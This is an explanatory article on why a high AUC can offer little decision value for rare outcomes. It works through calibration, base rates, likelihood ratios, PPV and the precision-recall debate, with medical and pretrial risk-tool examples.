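# Why a high AUC can still offer little decision value when outcomes are rare and past decisions say little about them

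## What the AUC measures and what it leaves out

Hospitals, courts, child protection agencies and companies that run AI systems use scores to pick out the cases that need attention. A score is a number that a formula, a model or a person assigns to each case, with higher numbers for cases that look more likely to end in some yes-or-no outcome. The outcome might be that a cancer returns, a released prisoner reoffends or a child comes to harm. A case in which the outcome occurs is called an event. Researchers often summarize how well a score separates events from non-events with a single number, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. A score that ranks cases no better than a coin toss has an AUC of 0.5, and one that ranks every event above every non-event has an AUC of 1.

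A high AUC does not by itself show that acting on the score does more good than harm, though readers easily take it that way. Because of how the curve is constructed, the AUC is least informative on this point when events are rare.

### From a table of counts to a curve

UCSF's *Risk Predictions*, a course chapter on medical testing, works through an example with an invented disease. Three hundred patients have had surgery for a tumour. A laboratory called Bleakhaus sorts them into three equal groups by their predicted risk that the tumour will return within five years, and the doctors then wait to see whose tumours return.

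| Predicted risk | Patients | Tumour returned | Tumour did not return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 33 | 67 |
| 35% | 100 | 17 | 83 |
| 20% | 100 | 11 | 89 |
| Total | 300 | 61 | 239 |

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the event occurs, here 61 of 300, or 20%. To act on the predictions, doctors have to choose a cut-off, the score from which they will treat a patient as high risk. Each patient at or above it is a flag. Two proportions then describe the result. Sensitivity is the share of events that the cut-off flags, and the false positive rate is the share of non-events that it flags. (Medical papers often give specificity instead, which is one minus the false positive rate.)

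A 50% cut-off flags 33 of the 61 recurrences, a sensitivity of 54%, and 67 of the 239 patients who stayed well, a false positive rate of 28%. Lowering the cut-off to 35% raises the sensitivity to 82% and the false positive rate to 63%. Both rates are 100% when everyone is flagged and zero when no one is. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and sensitivity on the vertical axis. Joining the points for Bleakhaus with straight lines gives an area under the curve of 0.65.

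Hanley and McNeil (1982) explained in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* that this area is the probability that a randomly chosen event case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-event case, with a tie counting as half. In the table, there are 61 × 239 = 14,579 ways to pair a patient whose tumour returned with one whose tumour did not. The first patient had the higher predicted risk in 7,189 of these pairs, and the two had the same risk in 4,601. Adding half the ties to 7,189 and dividing by the total gives 0.65 again. Hanley and McNeil ran the same check on one reader's ratings of 109 brain scans, made on a five-point scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. Counting pairs gave 0.893, exactly the area under the curve drawn by joining the points with straight lines. The two calculations agree however the scores are distributed.

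The AUC therefore measures discrimination, meaning how well a score separates event cases from non-event cases, and it depends only on how the score ranks them.

### What can change without moving the AUC

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so stretching, shrinking or shifting them doesn't affect it unless cases change places. UCSF's chapter has a second laboratory, PolyANA, which sorts the same patients into the same three groups as Bleakhaus but gives their risks as 25%, 10% and 5%. The two ROC curves are identical. Yet the tumour came back in 33%, 17% and 11% of patients in the three groups, so Bleakhaus predicted far too many recurrences and PolyANA too few. Both laboratories lack calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates.

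If a doctor gave chemotherapy only when a patient's risk exceeded some threshold, the number of patients treated would vary greatly depending on which laboratory did the test. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) give a more extreme example in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*. They imagine dividing by 100 every probability from ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Even women at extremely high risk would then be advised against advanced surgery, but the AUC would not change.

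Good calibration does not make up for poor discrimination either. UCSF's third laboratory, AgnoSIA, gives every patient a risk of 20%, which is correct on average but useless for deciding who should have chemotherapy.

The AUC also does not depend on the base rate. Suppose that ten times as many patients had stayed well in each of Bleakhaus's groups, making 670, 830 and 890 healthy patients. The base rate would fall from 20% to 2.5%. The false positive rate at each cut-off would stay the same, because its numerator and denominator would both grow tenfold. Sensitivity would also stay the same, because it does not involve the healthy patients, so no point on the curve would move. Smithson, in *The Receiver Operating Characteristic Area Under the Curve (or Mean Ridit)*, lists both insensitivity to the base rate and invariance under any transformation that preserves order among the reasons researchers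 have given for adopting the AUC as a general measure of effect.

The AUC is insensitive to the base rate provided that the scores among events and among non-events keep the same distributions. If a clinic starts to see fewer events because the obvious cases now go elsewhere, the remaining events will be harder to tell from non-events and the AUC will drop. The drop is due to the change in the mix of cases, since rarity alone would not lower the AUC.

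### A worked example with rare events

An invented example illustrates these definitions when events are rare. An office handles 10,000 cases, of which 200 turn out to be events, a base rate of 2%. A tool scores each case, with an AUC of 0.75. The scores for events and the scores for non-events each follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, with the same spread.

Those facts fix how far apart the two groups lie. The difference between a random event score and a random non-event score is itself normally distributed, with a spread √2 times that of either group, and the AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero. Turning that around gives the formula that Salgado (2018), in *Transforming the area under the normal curve (AUC) into Cohen's d*, uses for his conversion tables:

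d = √2 × z(AUC)

Here d is the distance between the group means in standard deviations (Cohen's d), and z(AUC) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability equal to the AUC. For an AUC of 0.75, z is 0.674 and d is 0.954, so the average event scores about one standard deviation above the average non-event, and the two groups overlap heavily.

Measuring the cut-off in standard deviations above the non-event mean gives these points on the ROC curve:

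| Cut-off | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83% | 50% |
| 1 | 48% | 16% |
| 2 | 15% | 2.3% |

The rows would be the same if 5,000 of the 10,000 cases were events. Rarity does change how precisely a study can estimate the AUC. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error in the estimate. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, it is about 0.017 with 200 events and 9,800 non-events, so most studies of this size would report an AUC between 0.72 and 0.78. If the 10,000 cases were evenly split, the standard error would be about 0.005.

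Before the tool existed, the office's staff used their own judgment to pick 2,000 of the 10,000 cases to act on. They picked 50 of the 200 cases that had events, and the other 150 were among the 8,000 they passed over.

### Three facts that a decision needs

Whether the office should act on the score depends on the base rate, the costs of false positives and false negatives, and what the staff would do without the tool, none of which is used to calculate the AUC.

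The base rate determines how many non-events can be flagged by mistake, and so affects the positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that turn out to be events. The false positive rate at the strictest cut-off in the table is only 2.3%, but across 9,800 non-events it produces 223 false flags, more than the number of events in the whole caseload. In *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models*, Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues (2026) conclude from this kind of arithmetic that the AUC can be deceptive when events are rare, and they often prefer the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity.

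Van Calster and colleagues defend the AUC. They argue that it has a clear interpretation and was never meant to reflect the costs of errors, whereas the area under the precision-recall curve has no clear interpretation and mixes discrimination with something else, because it changes with the base rate. Both sides accept the numbers but disagree over whether to blame the AUC or the people who treat it as a measure of usefulness. Van Calster and colleagues have the better case, since the precision-recall curve doesn't account for the costs of errors either. They include the AUC among the measures that every test of a medical model should report, along with a calibration plot and a measure of clinical utility.

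The AUC doesn't account for the relative harm of a missed event and a false flag, which are rarely equally harmful. The ADNEX model had an AUC of 0.91 among 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. Clinicians in different countries, asked how high the risk of malignancy should be before a woman has advanced surgery, gave answers from 5% to 40%. A surgeon who acts at 5% accepts up to 19 operations on benign tumours for each operation on a malignant one, while a surgeon who acts at 40% accepts at most 1.5. The AUC is 0.91 for both, though they would use the model very differently and could reasonably disagree about how much it helps.

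The AUC also leaves out what Van Calster and colleagues call the default decision, the one people would make with no predictive information. If surgeons would otherwise give every woman the advanced operation, the model can help only by sparing some women surgery they do not need. If they would otherwise operate conservatively on everyone, it can help only by finding cancers. In the office with 10,000 cases, the staff would otherwise choose 2,000 themselves, so the tool has to improve on their choice. Unlike the AUC, net benefit allows a comparison with the default, because it weighs true flags against false ones at a stated ratio and so combines the base rate and the consequences of errors in one figure.

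### "Fair", "good" and "excellent"

Many authors nonetheless describe AUC values in words, but their scales differ. An AUC of 0.75 is "fair" on the scale in *Determining the quality of life-aged care consumer threshold*, a study of older people in long-term care, and "good" on the scale in *Determinants of early lactation failure in mothers of moderately preterm neonates*. It is "excellent" in CSG Justice Center's *Risk Assessment Instruments Validated and Implemented in Correctional Settings* (2020), a review of American tools for predicting reoffending, where the top category starts at 0.71.

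The correctional scale at least has a traceable origin. Its reviewers based it on conventional sizes of Cohen's d, using the conversion table in *Comparing Effect Sizes in Follow-Up Studies* (Rice and Harris, 2005). "Excellent" means that the average reoffender scored at least about 0.8 standard deviations above the average non-reoffender. The distance for the tool in the worked example is 0.954, so it rates "excellent". It would get the same rating if only one case in a million were an event, or if a false flag led to years in prison. The review prints only the labels for the tools it covers and offers the detailed statistics on request, so a prison official who reads it sees "good" or "excellent" and no number.

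Most of the other scales seem to be based on a preference for round numbers. White, Parsons and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of questionable research practices in clinical prediction models*, found no clear origin for the usual boundaries at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and judged that they have "no scientific basis". To see whether the boundaries distort research, they took 306,888 AUC values from abstracts in PubMed, the main database of medical papers, and compared their distribution with a smooth curve. There were more values than expected just above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and fewer just below. The most likely explanation is that some researchers reanalyse their data, or pick among several models, until the result crosses a boundary. Journals' preference for good results could produce a similar pattern, but the excess also appeared in *PLOS ONE*, which does not select papers for their impact or novelty.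 A published AUC just above a boundary, such as 0.71, may therefore overstate even how well the model ranks cases.

A worse mistake is to read the labels as grades of usefulness. *Translational biomarker discovery in clinical metabolomics*, a tutorial on finding chemical signs of disease, presents its scale from "fail" to "excellent" as a rough guide to a marker's "utility". But utility depends on the base rate, the consequences of each decision and the default decision, and the same AUC is compatible with any combination of them. Van Calster and colleagues hold that no AUC threshold shows that a model is useful, whether events are rare or common. In *From code to clinic*, de Hond (2023) finds the labels largely arbitrary and asks researchers to report net benefit when they want to show value for decisions.

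The bands can also influence the choice of cut-off. *Guidelines for setting cut-off scores in AUC (AUC-GUIDE)* recommends a strategy for each range of AUC. For an AUC between 0.7 and 0.8, one option is the cut-off that maximises Youden's index, which is sensitivity minus the false positive rate. In the worked example, that cut-off lies halfway between the two group means and flags 137 of the 200 events along with 3,103 non-events, about a third of the caseload. Van Calster and colleagues point out that maximising the index treats sensitivity and specificity as equally important and in effect sets the risk threshold at the base rate, so the office would act on every case with a risk above 2%. That may be sensible if acting means a phone call, but if it means a full investigation, the office would have to open 3,240 investigations to reach 137 events.

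## How a low base rate turns a good ranking into mostly false alarms

At the Youden cut-off, the office would open 3,240 investigations, and 3,103 of them would be false alarms, because the caseload contains 49 non-events for every event. Bayes' rule, which updates a probability given new evidence, gives the exact size of this effect.

### From the odds before a flag to the odds after it

The rule is easiest to use with odds. The odds of an event are the number of events divided by the number of non-events, which in the office is 200 to 9,800, or 1 to 49. A tool flags 200 × sensitivity of the events and 9,800 × false positive rate of the non-events. Dividing the first product by the second gives the odds among flagged cases:

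odds after a flag = odds before × (sensitivity ÷ false positive rate)

The ratio in brackets is the likelihood ratio, the factor by which a flag multiplies the odds of the event. Dividing the new odds by one plus those odds gives the positive predictive value (PPV). At a cut-off one standard deviation above the non-event mean, the office's tool has a sensitivity of 48% and a false positive rate of 16%, so its likelihood ratio is 3.0. A flag therefore raises the odds from 1/49 to 3/49, which gives a PPV of 3/52, or about 6%.

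| Cut-off | Likelihood ratio | True flags | False flags | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 | 166 | 4,900 | 3.3% |
| 1 | 3.0 | 96 | 1,555 | 5.8% |
| 2 | 6.5 | 30 | 223 | 12% |
| 3 | 15 | 4 | 13 | 24% |

A stricter cut-off makes each flag more likely to be correct, but the tool then misses more events. At a cut-off of 3, flagged cases have a 24% risk, compared with a base rate of 2%. About three in four flags are still false, and the tool misses 196 of the 200 events.

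The same arithmetic applies when a doctor tests a single patient. *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies* describes a patient with a 5% chance of a broken scaphoid, a small bone in the wrist, and a scan with 85% sensitivity and 75% specificity. The likelihood ratio of a positive scan is 85 ÷ 25 = 3.4, so a positive result raises the chance of a fracture only to about 15%. Many of the surgeons in the study neglected the base rate to some degree when judging scenarios like this.

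Suicide is a harder case. *The 'double whammy' of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* (Fanshawe and Fazel, 2021) reports that the risk of death by suicide is below 1% in most populations, and that the PPV of many prediction rules may be under 1% even in high-risk groups. One review it cites judged 35 studies of suicide prediction partly against targets of 80% sensitivity and 50% specificity, and found every study either too inaccurate or at high risk of bias. Even a rule that met both targets would have a likelihood ratio of only 1.6, which gives a PPV of 1.6% at a base rate of 1%.

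Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a psychological test is worth using only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They complained that researchers could seldom check this because base rates were "virtually never reported". According to a later study, *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, they had also noticed colleagues confusing a sign's sensitivity with its predictive accuracy. At the office's cut-off of 1, sensitivity is 48% and predictive accuracy is 6%.

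The office's tool fails their test. Predicting "no event" for every case would be right 9,800 times out of 10,000. At a cut-off of 2, the tool is right in about 9,607 cases, made up of 30 events and 9,577 non-events. Compared with predicting "no event" every time, each true flag adds one correct decision and each false flag removes one, so a tool does better only if more than half of its flags are true. This is why a PPV of 50% is a natural benchmark. But the test counts a missed event and a false flag as equally bad, so a tool that fails it may still be worth using.

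### The likelihood ratio that a flag needs

Turning the odds formula round shows how informative a flag must be to reach a chosen PPV:

required likelihood ratio = (target PPV ÷ (1 − target PPV)) × ((1 − base rate) ÷ base rate)

At a PPV of 50%, the odds that a flag is correct are 1, so the required likelihood ratio equals the number of non-events per event. At a 3% base rate that is 97 ÷ 3, or about 32, so the tool must flag events at about 32 times the rate at which it flags non-events.

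*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies this bound to the tools that American courts use on more than a million defendants a year to judge whether they are safe to release before trial. In most places, police arrest between 2% and 5% of released defendants for a violent felony before their trial. Pollanen acknowledges that the formula is standard in epidemiology and presents its application to "high-risk" labels as new. The bound holds for any way of flagging people, including a scoring formula, a neural network or a judge's decision.

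| Likelihood ratio needed for a PPV of | 10% base rate | 5% base rate | 3% base rate | 2% base rate | 1% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3 | 6.3 | 11 | 16 | 33 |
| 50% | 9 | 19 | 32 | 49 | 99 |
| 75% | 27 | 57 | 97 | 147 | 297 |
| 90% | 81 | 171 | 291 | 441 | 891 |

The tools in use seem to reach likelihood ratios between about 2 and 6. Pollanen's direct estimate comes from COMPAS, a commercial risk score, and records that ProPublica published on 4,743 people in Broward County, Florida. The "high risk" label for violence was given to 39.6% of those who later reoffended violently and 9.2% of those who did not, which gives a likelihood ratio of 4.3 (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 5.8). The base rate was 17.3%, because the data define violent reoffending more broadly than arrest for a violent felony before trial. At that base rate, the PPV was 47%.

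Pollanen then applies the likelihood ratio of 4.3 to the base rates that courts usually face before trial. The PPV falls to 18% at a base rate of 5%, 12% at 3% and 8% at 2%. At 3%, the confidence interval for the likelihood ratio gives a PPV between about 9% and 15%. These projections assume that COMPAS would separate people by risk as well for the rarer outcome as it did for the more common one. On Pollanen's figures, a court that relied on the label at a 3% base rate would detain between eight and nine people for each violent offence it prevented, even if detention prevented every offence that a flagged person would have committed.

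Evidence on other tools is less direct, since most validation studies publish an AUC but no PPV. Pollanen cites a review of 19 instruments with a median AUC of 0.68 for violent reoffending, and a statewide study of the Public Safety Assessment, the most widely adopted modern tool, with AUCs from 0.64 to 0.66. A stricter cut-off would raise the likelihood ratio, so the "wall" applies to a particular cut-off, not to every cut-off a score allows. Pollanen replies that a cut-off strict enough to bring the Public Safety Assessment above 50% PPV at a 3% base rate would flag very few people and miss most of the offenders. In the normal model of the worked example, with an AUC of 0.65, that cut-off would lie about 6.5 standard deviations above the average non-event, where a tool would flag practically nobody.

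### Why recalibration cannot help

Developers often respond to a disappointing tool by recalibrating it, which means rescaling its scores until the predicted risks match the observed rates. Pollanen proves that this does not change the likelihood ratio. If a strictly increasing function f turns every score s into f(s), a case lies above the old cut-off t exactly when its new score lies above f(t). The tool therefore flags the same people at the new cut-off, so its sensitivity, its false positive rate and the ratio between them stay the same.

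Isotonic regression, a common recalibration method, can give neighbouring scores the same value, which removes some possible cut-offs but creates no better ones. Recalibration is still useful because it can replace a stated risk of 50% with an accurate 12%. The theorem applies to a single rescaling for everybody. New information about the defendants, or a separate rescaling for each group, can change their order, which can in turn change the likelihood ratio.

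Pollanen also argues that heavy policing can lower the PPV a tool can reach. Many tools count entries on a person's record, such as earlier arrests, and flag people above a certain count. Suppose two groups reoffend equally often and their reoffenders have similar records, but police attention has left more entries on the records of one group's non-reoffenders. In Pollanen's numerical example, a tool counts ten possible entries. Among people who will not reoffend, each entry appears on 15% of records in the less policed group and 35% in the more policed one. Sensitivity is 62.4% in both groups, but the false positive rate is 1.1% in the less policed group and 14.8% in the other. At a 3% base rate, the PPV is 64% in the less policed group and 11% in the more policed one. If reoffenders in the more policed group also had somewhat longer records, the sixfold gap in PPV would shrink to about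 fivefold.

The COMPAS data fit the prediction. Black defendants had on average 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as white defendants, and their false positive rate was 2.9 times as high (14.2% against 4.9%). Pollanen offers this as an illustration and does not claim that it shows policing to be the cause.

Pollanen's strongest objection to the whole argument is that the true base rate among all defendants may be higher than the observed one. Researchers can observe reoffending only among people whom judges released, and judges try to detain the most dangerous. Even if the rate were 6% instead of 3%, the required likelihood ratio would still be about 16. This check covers only the base rate. Detention could also distort the measured likelihood ratio by removing from the data the defendants who were easiest to recognise as dangerous.

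Pollanen also states some narrower limits. The results for COMPAS in one Florida county do not represent every modern tool, and re-arrest reflects police activity as well as behaviour. The policing model is simplified and leaves out how predictions can influence later policing. The conclusions apply to individual decisions that require high confidence, such as detention, and do not rule out using prediction for planning or offers of help. Pollanen uses a PPV of 50% by analogy with the civil standard of proof, "more likely than not", without claiming that the law requires it, and a reader can put any other target into the formula.

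### How high the AUC would have to be

A PPV target doesn't limit how many events the tool misses. Suppose the office wants to catch half of its 200 events, with at least half of its flags correct. It then needs 100 true flags and can have no more than 100 false ones, a false positive rate of at most 100 ÷ 9,800, or 1.02%.

Under the normal model, these two demands determine the AUC. In a normal distribution, 1.02% of values lie more than 2.32 standard deviations above the mean, so the cut-off must be 2.32 standard deviations above the mean of the non-events. Half of a normal distribution lies above its mean, so to catch half the events the cut-off must also be at the mean of the events. The distance d between the two means is therefore 2.32. Rearranging the earlier formula, d = √2 × z(AUC), gives z(AUC) = 2.32 ÷ 1.41 = 1.64. A standard normal variable falls below 1.64 with a probability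 of about 0.95, so the office needs an AUC of about 0.95.

For any base rate, the same steps give a highest false positive rate of half the base rate divided by one minus the base rate.

| Base rate | Likelihood ratio needed | Highest false positive rate | Distance d | AUC needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 5.6% | 1.59 | 0.87 |
| 3% | 32 | 1.5% | 2.16 | 0.94 |
| 2% | 49 | 1.0% | 2.32 | 0.95 |
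| 1% | 99 | 0.51% | 2.57 | 0.97 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 0.05% | 3.29 | 0.99 |

The office's tool, with its AUC of 0.75, would raise 1,666 false flags to catch the same 100 events. When one case in a thousand is an event, as may happen when a monitor looks for misbehaviour by AI systems, even a tool with an AUC of 0.99 misses half the events, and half its flags are false.

These figures assume that the scores of events and non-events are equally spread. If the scores of events were spread twice as widely, some events would look like ordinary non-events and others would stand out clearly. The office could then reach its goal at a 2% base rate with an AUC of 0.85, because 2.32 ÷ √(1² + 2²) is 1.04, and a standard normal variable falls below 1.04 with a probability of 0.85. Calculating the PPV therefore requires knowing the shape of the ROC curve at strict thresholds, not just the AUC and the base rate.

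### Whether the AUC misleads when events are rare

Some researchers conclude that the AUC is misleading for rare events and that the area under the precision-recall curve should replace it. Precision is another name for PPV, and recall for sensitivity. The best-known case for the curve is *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015), which compares two sets of 20 cases, one with ten events and one with five. In both sets, an imaginary tool has a sensitivity of 60% and a false positive rate of 40%, so its point on a ROC plot is the same. Its PPV is 60% in the balanced set and 33% in the other. Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that people take false comfort from ROC plots because of "an intuitive but wrong interpretation of specificity".

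That is a fair complaint about how people read the plot, but later papers have wrongly treated it as a fault of the AUC itself. The AUC pairs every event with every non-event, so each event has the same weight however many non-events there are. *VAE-Inf (2026)*, a paper on a method for classifying rare cases, is therefore wrong to warn that abundant normal cases may dominate the AUC. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection (2026)* explains more accurately that the AUC favours neither class but does not reflect the absolute number of errors, because a great many false positives may barely change the false positive rate.

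Van Calster and colleagues reject the description of the AUC as misleading. They argue that critics who say it ignores the costs of errors confuse how rare an event is with how bad it is to miss one. They add that the precision-recall curve leaves out true negatives, the cases that a tool correctly does not flag. In medicine these are often patients who are spared an unnecessary treatment, so leaving them out is an unstated value judgement.

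Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, tested the claim that rare events inflate the AUC. They simulated three classifiers of different skill on 10,000 cases, with one event for every 1, 9 or 99 non-events, and repeated each simulation 1,000 times. Each classifier's typical AUC stayed the same at every ratio, while its precision-recall area changed drastically. Subtracting the score of a random classifier, or dividing by it, did not remove the precision-recall area's dependence on the base rate. The office's tool has a precision-recall area of about 0.07 at a 2% base rate, but the same ranking would give about 0.74 if half the cases were events.

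In one of their simulations, the same point on the ROC curve gave a PPV of 0.87 with nine non-events per event and 0.39 with ninety-nine. Both figures imply a likelihood ratio of about 60, so the difference comes from the base rate. A reader who knows the base rate can use Bayes' rule to calculate the PPV from the ROC curve.

The AUC can favour the wrong tool, as its critics argue. *Is the new model better?* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2020) compared two models that predict ovarian failure in women who survived cancer as children. Of 875 survivors, 50 had the condition. One model used the prescribed radiation dose, and the other used a costlier estimate of the dose that reached the ovaries. The prescribed-dose model had the higher AUC, 0.96 against 0.94, but its average precision, the usual estimate of the precision-recall area, was 0.46 against 0.68. The prescribed-dose model put 13 women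 in its highest risk group, of whom 6 had ovarian failure, while the ovarian-dose model put 37 there, of whom 30 did.

Someone choosing by AUC would have concluded that the better dose measurement was not worth paying for. The size of each model's high-risk group depends partly on calibration, because the group includes only women whose predicted risk was at least 50%. Average precision depends only on the ranking. Zhou and colleagues show that it gives extra weight to how well a model separates events from non-events among its highest scores, and that this weight grows as events become rarer.

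McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reached the same mathematics and drew a different lesson from it. Set the cut-off at the score of each event in turn. Let F be the false positive rate there, and R the share of all cases that score above it. Then

AUC = 1 − average of F

precision-recall area = 1 − (1 − base rate) × average of (F ÷ R)

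Near the top of the ranking R is tiny, so dividing by it makes each false positive there count heavily. The smallest possible improvement to a ranking is to swap a non-event with an event ranked just below it. In the office, every such swap raises the AUC by the same amount, one part in 1.96 million. Swapping the first and second cases raises average precision by 0.0025, while swapping the 1,000th and 1,001st raises it by less than 0.0000004.

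The choice between the two areas therefore depends on where in the ranking errors matter, which rarity does not determine. McDermott and colleagues recommend the precision-recall area when false positives are expensive and only the top candidates go forward, as when a drug company picks molecules for costly laboratory tests. They recommend the AUC when nobody yet knows how people will use the model, or when a missed event is the worse error, as in early cancer screening. In screening, the important mistakes are events with low scores, and the precision-recall area gives those the least weight.

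The extra weight that precision-recall area gives to the top of the ranking can also harm groups with fewer events. McDermott and colleagues prove that if one group's base rate is low enough, and the scores are well calibrated for that group, the correction that most improves precision-recall area will involve only cases from the other group. In simulations with base rates of 5% and 1%, choosing improvements by precision-recall area favoured the 5% group, and in one procedure the ranking within the 1% group got worse. Choosing by AUC improved both groups together. Tests on four public datasets gave weaker support. Results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, but precision-recall area favoured the group with more events more strongly as the gap in base rates grew.

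The advice to prefer the precision-recall area for rare events nonetheless spread widely. McDermott and colleagues searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that repeated the claim. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and 135 cited only works that do not make the claim. Richardson and colleagues trace the idea to an aside in a paper by Davis and Goadrich, who supported it with intuition but did not demonstrate it.

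Richardson and colleagues suggest a compromise, the partial AUC, which measures the area only up to a low false positive rate such as 10%. In their simulations it distinguished two classifiers that had similar full AUCs but performed differently at the top of the ranking, and it did not change with the base rate. Van Calster and colleagues object that the tolerable false positive rate itself depends on the base rate and the sensitivity, so the decision does not justify a fixed limit. In the office, a false positive rate of 10% would mean 980 false flags and at most 200 true ones.

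The critics have found a real gap, but the precision-recall area is a poor way to fill it because it averages over every possible cut-off, including those nobody would choose. Once an office has chosen a cut-off, the sensitivity and false positive rate at that cut-off, together with the local base rate, give the PPV directly. For the courts, Pollanen similarly recommends that studies report the likelihood ratio and PPV at the cut-offs in use, and that a judge who sees a "high violence risk" flag also see that such flags are right about one time in nine.

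## How to read a calibration table by tier

The PPV and likelihood ratio at a cut-off describe the flagged cases as one group. They don't show how the risk varies within that group or how many events lie just below the cut-off. A calibration table shows both. To build one, an analyst sorts the cases by score, divides them into tiers, and counts the events in each.

### The office's table

Sorting the office's 10,000 cases by score gives these tiers:

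| Tier | Cases | Events | Observed rate | Multiple of base rate | Share of all events |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 500 | 47 | 9.4% | 4.7 | 23.5% |
| Next 15% | 1,500 | 60 | 4.0% | 2.0 | 30% |
| Next 30% | 3,000 | 58 | 1.9% | 1.0 | 29% |
| Bottom half | 5,000 | 35 | 0.7% | 0.35 | 17.5% |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% | 1 | 100% |

A tier's observed rate is its number of events divided by its number of cases. In the top tier, this equals the PPV of a cut-off that flags 5% of the caseload. A lower tier's rate isn't the PPV of any cut-off, because a cut-off low enough to flag that tier also flags every tier above it. For example, flagging the top two tiers gives 107 events in 2,000 cases, a PPV of 5.4%.

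The multiple of the base rate is the tier's observed rate divided by the 2% average. The share of all events is the tier's events divided by the total of 200. Adding the shares from the top tier down gives the sensitivity at each boundary, which is 23.5% for the top tier, 53.5% for the top two and 82.5% for the top three.

The multiple also equals the tier's share of events divided by its share of cases, here 23.5% ÷ 5% = 4.7. A tier with 5% of the cases can contain at most 100% of the events, so its multiple cannot exceed 20. At a 2% base rate, even a perfect tool would therefore have a PPV of only 40% in its top 5%.

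Cases in the office's top tier have nearly five times the average risk, but 453 of the 500 had no event, and the tier holds under a quarter of the events in the caseload. The next two tiers each hold more events than the top one because they contain many more cases. Even the bottom half, where the risk is only 0.7%, has 35 events.

A tier with many times the base rate can also be so small that it contains few of the outcomes. *Reporting accuracy of rare event classifiers* discusses a tool that might identify patients with a 40% chance of dying soon, in a population where 2.3% do. That is 17 times the base rate, but if only one patient in a thousand scored that high, the group would include under 2% of the deaths.

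The observed rate is also an average over cases with different risks. The office's top tier has an observed rate of 9.4%, but in the normal model the risk runs from about 6% at the tier's lower edge to 18% for a case three standard deviations above the average non-event. Wide tiers also discard some of the ranking. Computing the AUC from the four rows alone, with ties counting half, gives 0.73 instead of 0.75.

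### Predicted risk beside the observed rate

Many tools give each case a predicted risk. Averaging these predictions within each tier and setting them beside the observed rates turns the table into a test of calibration. Here are three invented tools for the office's 10,000 cases:

| Tier | Office's tool: predicted | Observed | Flat tool: predicted | Observed | Inflated tool: predicted | Observed |
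|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 9% | 9.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% | 84% | 9.4% |
| Next 15% | 4% | 4.0% | 2.2% | 2.2% | 67% | 4.0% |
| Next 30% | 2% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 49% | 1.9% |
| Bottom half | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.9% | 1.9% | 26% | 0.7% |

Reading across a row shows calibration, and reading down an observed column shows discrimination. The flat tool is perfectly calibrated in every tier, but its AUC is about 0.52, and its top 500 cases contain 12 events, compared with about 10 in 500 cases picked at random.

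The inflated tool ranks the cases exactly as the office's tool does, so its AUC is also 0.75, but its predictions add up to about 4,180 events in a caseload that has 200. It predicts that 84% of the top cases will be events, but fewer than 10% are.

Because recalibration keeps the order of the cases, it can repair the inflated tool but not the flat one.

### What balancing the training data does to predicted risks

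The predictions are inflated because some developers balance the training data, a common step in machine learning that makes events and non-events equally frequent. They worry that the algorithm will otherwise miss a rare outcome.

Suppose the office had trained its tool on all 200 events and a random 200 of the 9,800 non-events. Keeping only one in 49 non-events would multiply the odds of an event by 49 at every score. The top tier's odds of 47 to 453 would become about 5 to 1, a risk of 84%.

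*Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with outcomes such as diabetes, sepsis survival and death in intensive care. The researchers trained each model on the original data and on three balanced versions, made by deleting non-events at random, duplicating events at random, or blending similar events into artificial ones. They then tested every trained model on data with the original event rate.

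Balancing hardly changed the AUC. The median change was between −0.002 and −0.01, depending on the method. Predicted risks became much less accurate.

One measure Andersen and colleagues used is the calibration intercept, which is 0 when predictions are right on average and negative when they are too high. It is based on the logarithm of the odds, so by the arithmetic above, its value after balancing should be minus the natural logarithm of the number of non-events per event. The table compares this predicted value with the intercepts they measured after duplicating events.

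| Outcome | Event rate | AUC, original data | AUC, balanced data | Intercept expected | Intercept measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease | 11.1% | 0.76 | 0.76 | −2.08 | −2.08 |
| Undiagnosed type 2 diabetes | 4.0% | 0.83 | 0.83 | −3.18 | −3.27 |
| Self-reported diabetes | 13.9% | 0.83 | 0.82 | −1.82 | −1.71 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care | 4.6% | 0.89 | 0.88 | −3.03 | −0.91 |

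On the original data, all four intercepts were between −0.20 and 0.05. In the first three rows, the distortion is almost exactly the size expected from the change in event rate, so dividing the predicted odds by the number of non-events per event would remove most of it.

The intensive care model is an exception. Deleting non-events gave it an intercept of −3.16, close to the expected value, but duplicating events moved the intercept much less. This may be because a flexible model can learn to recognise the duplicated cases individually. A developer therefore has to check the predictions against observed rates and cannot rely on a fixed correction.

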